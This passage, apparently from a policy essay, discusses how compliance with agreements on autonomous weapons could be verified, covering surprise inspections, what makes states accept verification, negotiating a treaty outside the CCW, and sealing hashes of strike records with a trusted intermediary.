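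Inspectors may also have powers that nobody uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one state demand a surprise inspection of another, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that no such inspection has ever taken place.

Whether states would accept these measures depends on how much they fear being cheated. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, finds that the most durable verification regimes arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. A lower threshold in a rival's loitering munition is a much smaller threat than a hidden nuclear missile, but a large swarm that could destroy an air force on the ground might be comparable.

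Because there is no mandate to negotiate a treaty under the CCW, AMC Insights suggests that willing states negotiate one outside it, with a deadline and majority votes, as they did for cluster munitions. States could also start without a treaty. Altmann proposes that a trusted intermediary hold the hashes of states' records as a confidence-building measure, so that a state accused of an unlawful strike could show that its records are the ones it sealed at the time.
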